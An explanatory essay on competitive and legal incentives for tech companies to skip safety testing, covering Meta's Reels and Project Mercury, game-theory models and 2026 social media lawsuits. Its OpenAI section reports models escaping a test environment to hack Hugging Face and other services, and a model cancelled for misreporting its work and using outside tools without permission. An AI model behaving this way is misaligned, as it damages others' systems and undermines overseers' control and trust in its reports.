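
Meta launched Instagram Reels, a feed of short videos, in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher who ran large ranking experiments at Meta, told the BBC that safety staff needed the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels before they could introduce a feature to protect users. He said those teams had "incentives to not let those products launch because toxic stuff gets more engagement".

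Motyl believes that Meta launched Reels without enough safeguards, and gave the BBC an internal research paper comparing comments on Reels with comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent on Reels, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent. The BBC report does not give the underlying rates, so the absolute increases may be small. The figures also do not show that better safeguards would have closed the gap, because Reels may have attracted a different audience. But they show that Meta had measured the problem, so poor measurement is not a good excuse in this case.

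Another former senior employee told the BBC that Meta put 700 staff into growing Reels while refusing safety teams' requests for two child protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring tool, CrowdTangle, was bought by Facebook in 2016, also remembered hearing that a team had just got 700 people for Reels while safety teams were struggling to get permission to hire a few.

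Those 12 jobs amount to less than 2% of the 700, but this makes Meta's spending on safety look smaller than it was. Meta already had tens of thousands of people working on safety and security, while Reels was new and needed staff. Managers also often refuse reasonable requests. The comparison is more useful as evidence of how much Meta valued one more employee in each area. It apparently expected more from the seven-hundredth person working on Reels than from one more specialist in protecting children. We would expect this if incentives shaped the decision, although the BBC's sources don't give Meta's reasons for refusing.

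Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims and told the BBC that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong". It cited its strict policies, its investment in safety over the past decade and its teen accounts with built-in protections. The denial may be sincere. In the example of the engineer and the bonus, the company does less safety work without anyone deliberately amplifying anything. In its published reply, Meta did not address the staffing figures or the claim that Reels teams could block safety features.

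One account does involve a deliberate decision. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, worked on a team that reduced the spread of borderline content. Tim said a senior vice president decided to stop limiting such posts if users were engaging with them, because Meta was losing to TikTok and its share price was down. He said people were asking where they could find "like 2%, 3% revenue for the next quarter". This is one anonymous person's account, but it suggests that competition led to the change. Even before TikTok's rise, Meta had not paid for most of the harm from borderline posts, yet it had paid a team to reduce them.

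### Two companies deciding whether to test

A simple game shows how competition could have this effect. Companies A and B are each about to release a chatbot. Each can test it for harm or skip the tests and release it sooner. The numbers are invented and stand for profits.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 12 |
| **A skips** | A gets 12, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

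If B tests, A gets 12 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A gets 7 by skipping and 5 by testing. A therefore does better by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 7, although each would have got 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Under the external cost argument, a company skips tests because other people bear the harm, so it has no reason to want a rule that makes everyone test. The companies in this game, however, would welcome such a rule because it would raise their profits from 7 to 10.

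Now suppose a company that skips its tests has an expected loss of 4 from incidents, such as a 10% chance of an accident that costs it 40. If B tests, A now gets 8 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A gets 3 by skipping and 5 by testing. Both therefore test. Any expected loss greater than 2 would have the same result, whether it came from departing customers, damage to the company's own systems or liability for harm it knew about.

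Testing is the better choice only if the company that skips it bears the loss. If an accident makes the public distrust all chatbots, half of the loss of 4 might fall on the rival. A would then get 10 whether it tests or skips if B tests, and 3 either way if B skips, so testing would no longer be the better choice.

Companies also compete for years, which gives them a chance to cooperate. Suppose each company tests until the other skips testing, and then skips forever. A company that skips first gains 2 that year but loses 3 in every later year, because it gets 7 instead of 10. If it weights each year's profits at a fraction d of the year before, the later losses add up to 3d/(1 − d). They exceed the gain of 2 when d is more than 0.4, and most companies give next year's profits much more weight than that.

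But this only works if companies can see what their rivals do. Rivals know immediately when a company releases a new model, but they can't tell how long the company spent testing it. Customers have the same difficulty, because AI developers publish few safety results that buyers could compare. If customers could see which chatbot was safer, some would pay more for it, and competition would encourage testing.

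### The time OpenAI allows for safety tests

OpenAI gives its testers much less time than it used to, according to a Financial Times report from April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter told the FT that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

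Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* gives the motive as keeping a lead over rival labs. The articles all rely on the Financial Times, so they do not corroborate one another. Testers are also likely to think they need more time whatever the deadline. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the newsletter to the updated Preparedness Framework. The company says in the framework that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated evaluations that can keep up.

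This is a reasonable answer for some tests. Software can put 100,000 questions about viruses to a model overnight, and a small update may not need six months of scrutiny. But a week-long test will not reveal harms that take months to develop, and researchers running human uplift trials need time to recruit people and watch them work. If OpenAI allowed only days for every test, it was choosing tests partly by how quickly they finish.

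Under the same framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In terms of the game, OpenAI has announced that it may skip some tests if a rival does. That might discourage a rival from skipping tests, as it does in the repeated game, but it could also allow the least careful developer to lower everyone's standards. The conditions limit this danger, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

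### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

The summer of 2026 provides good evidence that competition does not always override safety. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI continued working on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

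OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. In the game, a company that tests while its rival skips testing gets 5, the worst payoff. Anthropic had not skipped its tests, though, and OpenAI does not seem to have done badly, although the slowdown may have hurt it somewhat. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

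OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article from 28 September, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

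OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company wanted its development to be safe both internally and for users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI had promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even if other results looked good. It has now done so with a more capable model that was weeks or even days from release.

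Two circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. After the attack on Hugging Face, it knew how much a badly behaved agent could hurt it, much like the companies in the game that expect to lose 4. It also had new products to sell, since GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company whose newest model was a year old would have found the decision much harder.

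The alignment tests were also partly product tests. A business that pays for a coding agent will be angry if the agent claims to have fixed a bug that it never touched, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Outsiders would have benefited too, since a model that uses services without permission can damage other people's systems. The case is weaker evidence about harms that customers don't notice or complain about. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse results in the self-harm simulations, but the online experiment was more reassuring, so the two decisions are not strictly comparable.

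Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Publicly known cases are certainly rare, but companies may abandon other models before anyone outside hears about them. OpenAI confirmed this decision only after the Journal reported it.

### Slowing down together

If competition stops AI companies from testing more, they should want an agreement that binds all of them. OpenAI's leaders have begun asking for one. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, but notes that agreement could be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* was more sceptical, predicting a "reality check" about how hard it is to set a pace for AI at all, let alone get every leading developer to accept it.

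In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a company would pass it.

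The game predicts that a company stuck with 7 would make this proposal because it would prefer 10. The company could also have other motives. One that has just slowed down gains if its rivals have to slow down too, and one that is ahead may like a limit that keeps it there. Even under an agreement, each company would still be tempted to skip its tests secretly, because it would get 12 if the others kept their word. Each would therefore need a way to check what the others had done.

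## When a company can gain by not knowing

In the explanations so far, a company skips a safety test because it takes too much money or time. A company may also practice strategic ignorance, which means avoiding a test because its result could create a duty, lead to costs such as an expensive repair, or become evidence in court. A company can have these reasons to avoid a test even when the test is free and instant.

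Suppose the video app sends teenagers notifications at midnight that make them sleep less. If nobody at the company thought to check, that is an oversight, and someone can correct it by suggesting a study. If an analyst suggests one and managers refuse because a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain the results, they are choosing to stay ignorant. If the analyst runs the study and finds that teenagers are sleeping less, and the managers withhold the report, they are hiding something they know. These cases look the same to outsiders, because the company publishes no study in any of them.

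One sign of strategic ignorance is that the company would have run the study if it had been certain that no outsider could ever learn the result. This is hard to establish because people rarely write down that they avoided a study for fear of what outsiders might learn, and a company that refuses a study can nearly always point to a real weakness in its design.

### Why a free test can cost too much

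A company often can't ignore what it learns about a danger, because courts may treat it more harshly once it knows. So even free information can hurt the company, though it couldn't hurt someone deciding alone, who can always ignore it.

Suppose a company is about to launch a product that has a 20% chance of being harmful. A test that would show whether it is harmful costs $1 million, and fixing a harmful product costs $50 million. If the product is harmful, the company will have to pay $30 million in liability if it didn't know, or $200 million if it knew and did nothing.

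| Costs in $ million | Product is harmless (80%) | Product is harmful (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Test, and fix any harm | 1 | 51 | 11 |
| Test, but never fix | 1 | 201 | 41 |

Not testing saves the company $5 million on average. The price of the test hardly matters, because even with a free test the expected cost would be $10 million, compared with $6 million for not testing. If the problem would cause users $150 million of harm, testing and fixing it would cost the company an expected $11 million and spare users an expected $30 million of harm, so the company's cheapest choice is bad for everyone else.

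If liability for unknown harm were L, not testing would cost 0.2 × L, so testing would be cheaper if L exceeded $55 million. Doubling the penalty for known harm to $400 million would change nothing, because a company that tested and found harm would already choose the fix.

The company also gains more from not testing when it thinks harm is more likely. If the probability of harm is p, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 1 + 50p with testing and 30p without, so not testing saves 1 + 20p. That is $5 million when p is 20% and $11 million when it is 50%.

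Testing would be cheaper if the company could fix the product for less than $25 million. Companies therefore have little reason to avoid looking for faults that are cheap to repair, but much more reason to avoid asking whether the feature that earns most of their money causes the harm.

### How liability rules affect testing

The example assumes one legal rule, and economists have shown that other rules would give different results. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares two families of rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

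*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's result that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about risk as is worth learning. A company that will pay the full cost of any harm gains nothing by staying ignorant, and knowing the risk helps it choose the right precautions. In the example, the company would owe $150 million whether or not it knew of the risk, so not testing would cost it $30 million on average.

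Shavell found that under a negligence rule, whether companies learn enough depends on details such as whether a court looks only at the precautions a company took or also asks whether it should have investigated. In work with Louis Kaplow, he argued that negligence can also make people investigate too much, because someone who learns exactly what the law requires can meet the standard and escape liability altogether.

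Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can lead a company to prefer not knowing its risks, even under strict liability. An insurer charges a company that doesn't know its risk a premium based on the average risk. If the company investigates, it may learn that its product is dangerous, and a competitive insurer that knows this will charge more. A company that dislikes risk may prefer the average premium, even when the investigation is free and would help it prevent accidents. This probably matters less for a company as rich as Meta, which can absorb large losses itself, than for a small developer.

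### Rules that require disclosure

Forcing companies to publish what they know about risks is meant to stop them hiding it, but it can also stop them testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In their model, sellers refuse to test only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, customers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so sellers test and publish. When the law requires sellers to publish every result, customers assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, and judge it much less harshly than if they thought it was hiding a bad result.

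But testing usually costs money, and customers can't always tell why a company is silent. Polinsky and Shavell studied this more realistic case in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Suppose customers would pay $10 a month for a chatbot they knew was safe and $6 for one they knew was harmful. Half of all chatbots are harmful, but nobody can tell which without a test.

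If the law requires companies to disclose test results, a chatbot that passes its test sells for $10, one that fails sells for $6, and an untested one sells for $8. A tested chatbot sells for $8 on average, the same as an untested one, so no company would pay for testing.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of the companies test. Of every four companies, one tests and finds its chatbot safe, one tests and finds it harmful, and two don't test. The first publishes its result and charges $10, and the other three say nothing. Two of those three sell a chatbot of average risk and one sells a harmful chatbot, so customers will pay each of them (8 + 8 + 6)/3, or about $7.33. A company that tests has an equal chance of earning $10 or $7.33, an average of $8.67, compared with $7.33 if it doesn't test, so the test is worth $1.33 per customer per month.

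Companies therefore test more when they can keep bad results to themselves, but customers of the harmful chatbot pay $7.33 for something they value at $6. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of extra testing outweighs the harm of hiding results. The choice of rule doesn't matter if companies must compensate customers for all harm, because customers then don't need to know the risk. The model fits social media less well, since most users pay nothing, but a platform can still lose users, advertisers or political goodwill over bad news.

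If regulators could specify exactly which tests a company must run, mandatory disclosure would be clearly better. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. The rules also require mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

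### Project Mercury

The most detailed accusation that a company chose not to know is against Meta, over a study code-named Project Mercury. Most of the evidence comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that US school districts filed in November 2025 in a lawsuit against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The districts' lawyers quote internal documents that Meta had to hand over, and they chose quotations that help their case. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) notes that the documents themselves were not public at the time. Meta objected to how many of them the districts wanted to unseal.

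In late 2019 Meta planned to ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with others who carried on as usual. Meta and Nielsen, a research firm, would combine surveys with records of how people used Meta's apps and their phones to measure effects on wellbeing, polarization, news consumption and daily social life. Staff considered the design "of much higher quality" than outside research.

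Meta first tried the method in a pilot. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook Instagram* (2025) describes the project as covering both Facebook and Instagram. That was the plan, but the reported finding concerns only Facebook.

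Meta then stopped the project and attributed the result to "the existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, asked whether the effect could really be "all due to media conditioning/perception". One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if the results leaked, people would compare Meta to cigarette makers that had found in their own research that smoking was harmful and kept quiet.

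The districts allege that Meta never published the findings and lied to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked Facebook, as the company was then called, whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. It answered "No" to both questions. The pilot finding doesn't directly contradict these answers, because it was about people in general and what happened when they left Facebook. But the company had just seen people feel less depressed without Facebook, and could have given the senators a much more informative answer. The court has not ruled on whether Meta deceived anyone in this exchange. In a related case brought by US states, the judge refused to rule for Meta without a trial in the 2026 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, but made no finding about the specific statements that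 the states call deceptive.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, gave the company's fullest explanation for stopping the study in posts quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). Participants know when they are taking a break from Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Stone said Meta designed the study to overcome these expectation effects and ran the pilot to see whether the design worked. He wrote that it did not, so Meta stopped. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

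Expectation effects are a real problem, and it makes sense to abandon a method that fails in a pilot. But the pattern Stone describes can't show that expectations caused the improvement, because it has another explanation. People whom Facebook makes miserable are especially likely to believe that it is bad for them, and they should feel better when they leave.

Meta also had ways to reduce the problem. It could have relied more on measures less dependent on opinion, such as phone records of when people stopped scrolling at night. It could also have changed feeds in ways users wouldn't notice. Facebook did this in an experiment published in 2014, in which researchers altered how many positive and negative posts appeared in the feeds of about 689,000 people. The experiment caused a public outcry because users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part, so managers had reason to be wary of repeating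 it. But Meta could have asked for volunteers and told them only that their feeds might change.

The best evidence about Meta's motive would be how it treated a pilot with the opposite result. If a pilot had found that people felt lonelier without Facebook, and Meta had continued that study despite the same problem with expectations, that would suggest it stopped this one to avoid bad news. No such comparison is public. If a company continues only the studies whose pilots favor its products, its completed research will make those products look safer than they are, even if each study is sound.

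### What other deactivation experiments found

Meta did take part in some research of this kind. At about the time it was ending Mercury, it was helping academics run much larger deactivation experiments as part of the 2020 election project. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2025) report that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with a control group that left for only the first of those weeks. The same comparison for Instagram showed an improvement of 0.041 standard deviations.

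These effects are small. If scores followed a normal curve, the average person who left Facebook for six weeks would feel better than about 52% of the control group, instead of 50%. The Instagram result is also uncertain because, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) points out, it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. In an earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott and other economists found that four weeks off Facebook improved wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations.

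Participants' expectations could have inflated all of these results, so the true benefit of leaving may be even smaller. But the control group also spent a week away, which could have hidden some of the benefit if the effects of that week lasted. An average can also hide larger effects on some people. In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram one. These experiments also don't show what would happen if a teenager's whole class left at once.

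The quoted Mercury documents do not include the size of the effect in the pilot. By the usual rule of thumb, a study needs about 4,400 people per group to reliably detect an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations. If the pilot was small, either the effect was larger than in the later experiments or the pilot detected it by luck. A full study would have helped to determine which.

Meta let academics publish results like these, so it is hard to argue that the company was determined never to find out. It also kept studying the subject internally. According to the school districts' brief, Meta surveyed or interviewed over 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022, and in 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers for a school year. In early results from the second study, 28% of the teenagers reported difficulty controlling their use of Instagram. The districts say Meta never disclosed this.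 If so, the complaint is that Meta hid what it knew, which is different from refusing to find out.

Legal worries seem to have influenced which studies went ahead and how staff described them. The study of teenagers began only after a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee didn't want the project to have a cute acronym, because that would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

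### Research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on dangers to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Sattizahn said researchers in Germany learned that children had received demands for sex acts in virtual reality, and that Meta told the researchers to erase the evidence. Savage said she couldn't tell senators what percentage of children suffered such harms because Meta had not let her do the research.

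Weeks after Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, according to documents that current and former Meta employees gave Congress and The Washington Post reported on. Meta suggested that researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might keep their communications out of court, or could describe their findings more vaguely, avoiding words such as "illegal". Involving a lawyer in sensitive research is common and often sensible, but the advice also shows that Meta was thinking about how its research would look as evidence.

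Children's ages are an unusually clear case of knowledge creating a duty. Under US privacy law, a company that runs a general-audience service must get parents' permission to collect a child's data once it has actual knowledge that the child is under 13. A company that counts the young children on its service may therefore acquire obligations that a competitor avoids by checking less closely.

Meta said its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a "predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and wellbeing. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

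That could explain why Meta deleted a recording, but researchers can usually note that something happened without keeping a child's personal details. The 180 studies show that Meta had not banned such research, but not how many proposals it refused or whether any approved study measured what Savage wanted to know.

### Whether ignorance works in court

Strategic ignorance may be a poor legal strategy, because failing to test can itself be negligent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a US appeals court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products and must test them. American courts also recognise wilful blindness. Someone who believes that a fact is very probably true, and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, may be treated as if they knew it. The school districts accuse Snap of wilful blindness.

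Even a modest risk of such a ruling could change a company's decision. Suppose that in the earlier example a jury might treat the untested company as if it had known, and make it pay $200 million instead of $30 million. If the chance of that is more than about 15%, the company's expected liability for unknown harm exceeds $55 million and testing is cheaper. A memo in which a manager cancels a study for fear of lawsuits would probably raise the chance well above 15%.

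But plaintiffs have to show that a reasonable company would have run the test, and that the test would have found the harm. This is much easier for asbestos, which leaves scars in the lungs, than for a feed that may have made a depressed teenager slightly worse. There is no accepted list of safety tests a recommender should pass, and the company usually owns the data that could show what a test would have found. Ignorance is therefore a weaker legal defence than it first appears, but it is still useful where harm is hard to measure.

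### Whether lawsuits punish the companies that look hardest

The lawsuits over young people's use of social media, which led to verdicts and a settlement in 2026, draw heavily on the companies' own research. A company that has done more research gives plaintiffs more to quote. In the school districts' brief, the section on what Meta knew about harm is about 12 pages long, compared with about seven for TikTok, six for Snap and three for YouTube. Some of the difference probably reflects how many researchers Meta employed to study the problem, though Meta also runs two of the platforms in the case and may have done more harm.

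Researchers suffer as well. A co-author of Meta's earlier research on teenagers, unhappy with the company's public response to criticism, asked it to "stop throwing your researchers under the bus". A talented social scientist who sees this may prefer to work on user retention.

Publicity about bad test results can hurt a company even if it fixes the problem. If the results in the earlier example leaked and the company lost another $10 million in business, the expected cost of testing would rise from $11 million to $13 million. Testing would then be worthwhile only if liability for unknown harm exceeded $65 million. Journalists and lawyers who treat every unflattering study as a scandal could therefore lead companies to run fewer studies.

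Giving companies immunity for what they learn would not solve the problem by itself. If known harm cost the company in the example only $30 million, the same as unknown harm, the company would pay that rather than spend $50 million on a fix. It would also have no reason to buy the test, since the result would not change what it did. For the company to both test the product and fix it, the penalty for ignoring known harm has to stay high and the cost of unknown harm has to rise.

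## What lawsuits, mandatory assessment and outside audit change

A court can make a company pay for harm it didn't know about but should have looked for. A regulator can order the company to look for harm before it launches a product. Outside auditors can check what the company did and what it found. These remedies address different causes of the gap in testing, and by the end of 2026 governments and companies were trying all of them.

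### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Half was compensation and half was punishment, and Meta owed 70% of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her depression and anxiety, and whether defective design had caused her distress. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from most claims over what users post, so her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. Both companies disputed the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

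Meta's share of Kaley's award was $4.2 million, about what the company takes in every 11 minutes, based on the 2025 revenue of $201 billion reported by PBS. The bigger threat is the number of similar claims. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports about 2,400 more in federal court in California, from individuals, school districts, municipalities and states. If each ended in an award like Kaley's, Meta's share would total about $10 billion. That is only a rough guide, since many claims would probably fail and a state's claim could be worth far more than one person's.

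The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. In August a judge there added a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. New Mexico later won a $25 billion judgment, but *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) explains that this case was about data privacy.

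On 26 August, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Texas settled separately for $1 billion. Florida is still suing and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts".

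Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. More importantly, a fixed payment for past conduct doesn't change how much Meta earns from its next launch. If managers at Meta now test more carefully, they will do so because they expect new claims. They have some reason to expect them, since individuals and school districts can still sue. But according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, the settlement gives private parties no right to sue if Meta breaks its terms, and it sets no legal standard of care outside the participating states and territories.

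### What the settlement makes Meta measure

Most of the terms require changes to Meta's product. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default. Instagram had previously left this optional, and a safety team's own test results had not led it to change the default before the lawsuit.

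Fewer of the terms concern testing. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that it will keep "regularly evaluating" how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The six-hour requirement is easier to enforce because anyone with the records can check the response times. But it also gives moderators a reason to rush, which can lead to wrong answers.

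Under Meta's teen social media settlement, an independent auditor will check the company's compliance for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, interview staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). New Mexico's own court order did not provide for an auditor (Swift, 2026).

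The auditor's main task is to check that Meta has done what it promised. If the imaginary video app were under the same settlement, an auditor could confirm that the two-hour limit worked on every teenager's account even if a new recommender setting filled those two hours with more videos about self-harm. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the harm young people experience "must be independently measured". The auditor could do this with its access to raw data. It could have a daily sample of what teenagers saw labelled, much as Pinterest does, and compare the two groups in any experiment.

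Outsiders may learn little from the results. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, said the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents could not judge the data for themselves. However, JURIST says there will be public summaries. The auditor also cannot see material protected by attorney–client privilege, which might include some of the most relevant studies because of Meta's earlier advice about involving lawyers in sensitive research. Before approving the deal, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

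Bracy reports in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* that Meta has also promised to set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it. This could help researchers measure harm, but how much it helps will depend on what the data include. If the data show which version of Instagram each person had during Meta's experiments, researchers could ask users of each version about their sleep or mood and find out how a feature affects them. Data only on how long people used the app would leave researchers with the same ambiguous correlations as before. Teenagers who agree to share their data may also differ from those who refuse.

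Comparing Florida with Georgia could show whether the new limits help. Meta said the limits would apply in participating states and territories, so unless it extends them, teenagers in Georgia will have them and teenagers in Florida will not. If sleep improves more in Georgia than in Florida after the limits begin, the limits are a likely cause. To show that the lawsuits improved testing, the auditor would instead need to find that more of Meta's experiments measured harm after 2026 than before, and that bad results changed or stopped launches more often.

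### Whether liability discourages research

The states' claims "relied heavily on Meta's own internal research and communications", according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Using a company's research against it in court could discourage other companies from starting studies like Meta's abandoned Project Mercury, unless courts also increase liability for harm that a company never looked for.

But some of the evidence in Los Angeles came from measuring commercial success. According to an internal memo described by Michigan Public, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although users had to be at least 13. Cancelling safety studies would not have prevented Meta from creating that evidence. Meta would have had to stop measuring retention, which no large platform is likely to do.

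The New Mexico verdict also gives companies some reason to test for harm, because the jury punished Meta for misleading people about safety. The settlement separately forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features. A company that wants to tell parents its app is safe will therefore need some evidence, and one that has avoided testing will have little. But a company can avoid needing evidence by saying nothing about safety, or by describing its features without claiming that they work.

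It is not yet clear whether these pressures will, on balance, lead companies to study harm more or less. If the number of internal studies of harm falls at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap over the next few years, liability will have made strategic ignorance worse, even if the companies add more protections. An auditor with access to internal records could count these studies, but the number of published studies is not a reliable measure, since a company might publish less while researching more.

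### Paying states to bind a company's rivals

Meta says about $5.3 billion of its payment will be released only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each make a matching payment. Bansal and Hendrix report that the agreement also covers Snap. If the rivals accept equivalent obligations, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

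Meta's teen-use deal is an attempt to solve the problem in the earlier two-company game. Meta argues that teenagers who reach the limit on one app move to another. In late November, researchers quoted in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) agreed that the deal would be effective only if the other platforms joined. Even a new app could undo the deal if it attracted at least 5 million teenagers and kept them for 30 minutes a day over four months.

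Keller, a specialist in internet law, objects to a company "paying state officials a bounty" to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. Billions of dollars for the states now depend on whether Google and TikTok accept terms that Meta negotiated. Keller also argues that private settlements let officials obtain restrictions that the First Amendment would prevent them from passing as laws, and give teenagers and other users no real chance to object.

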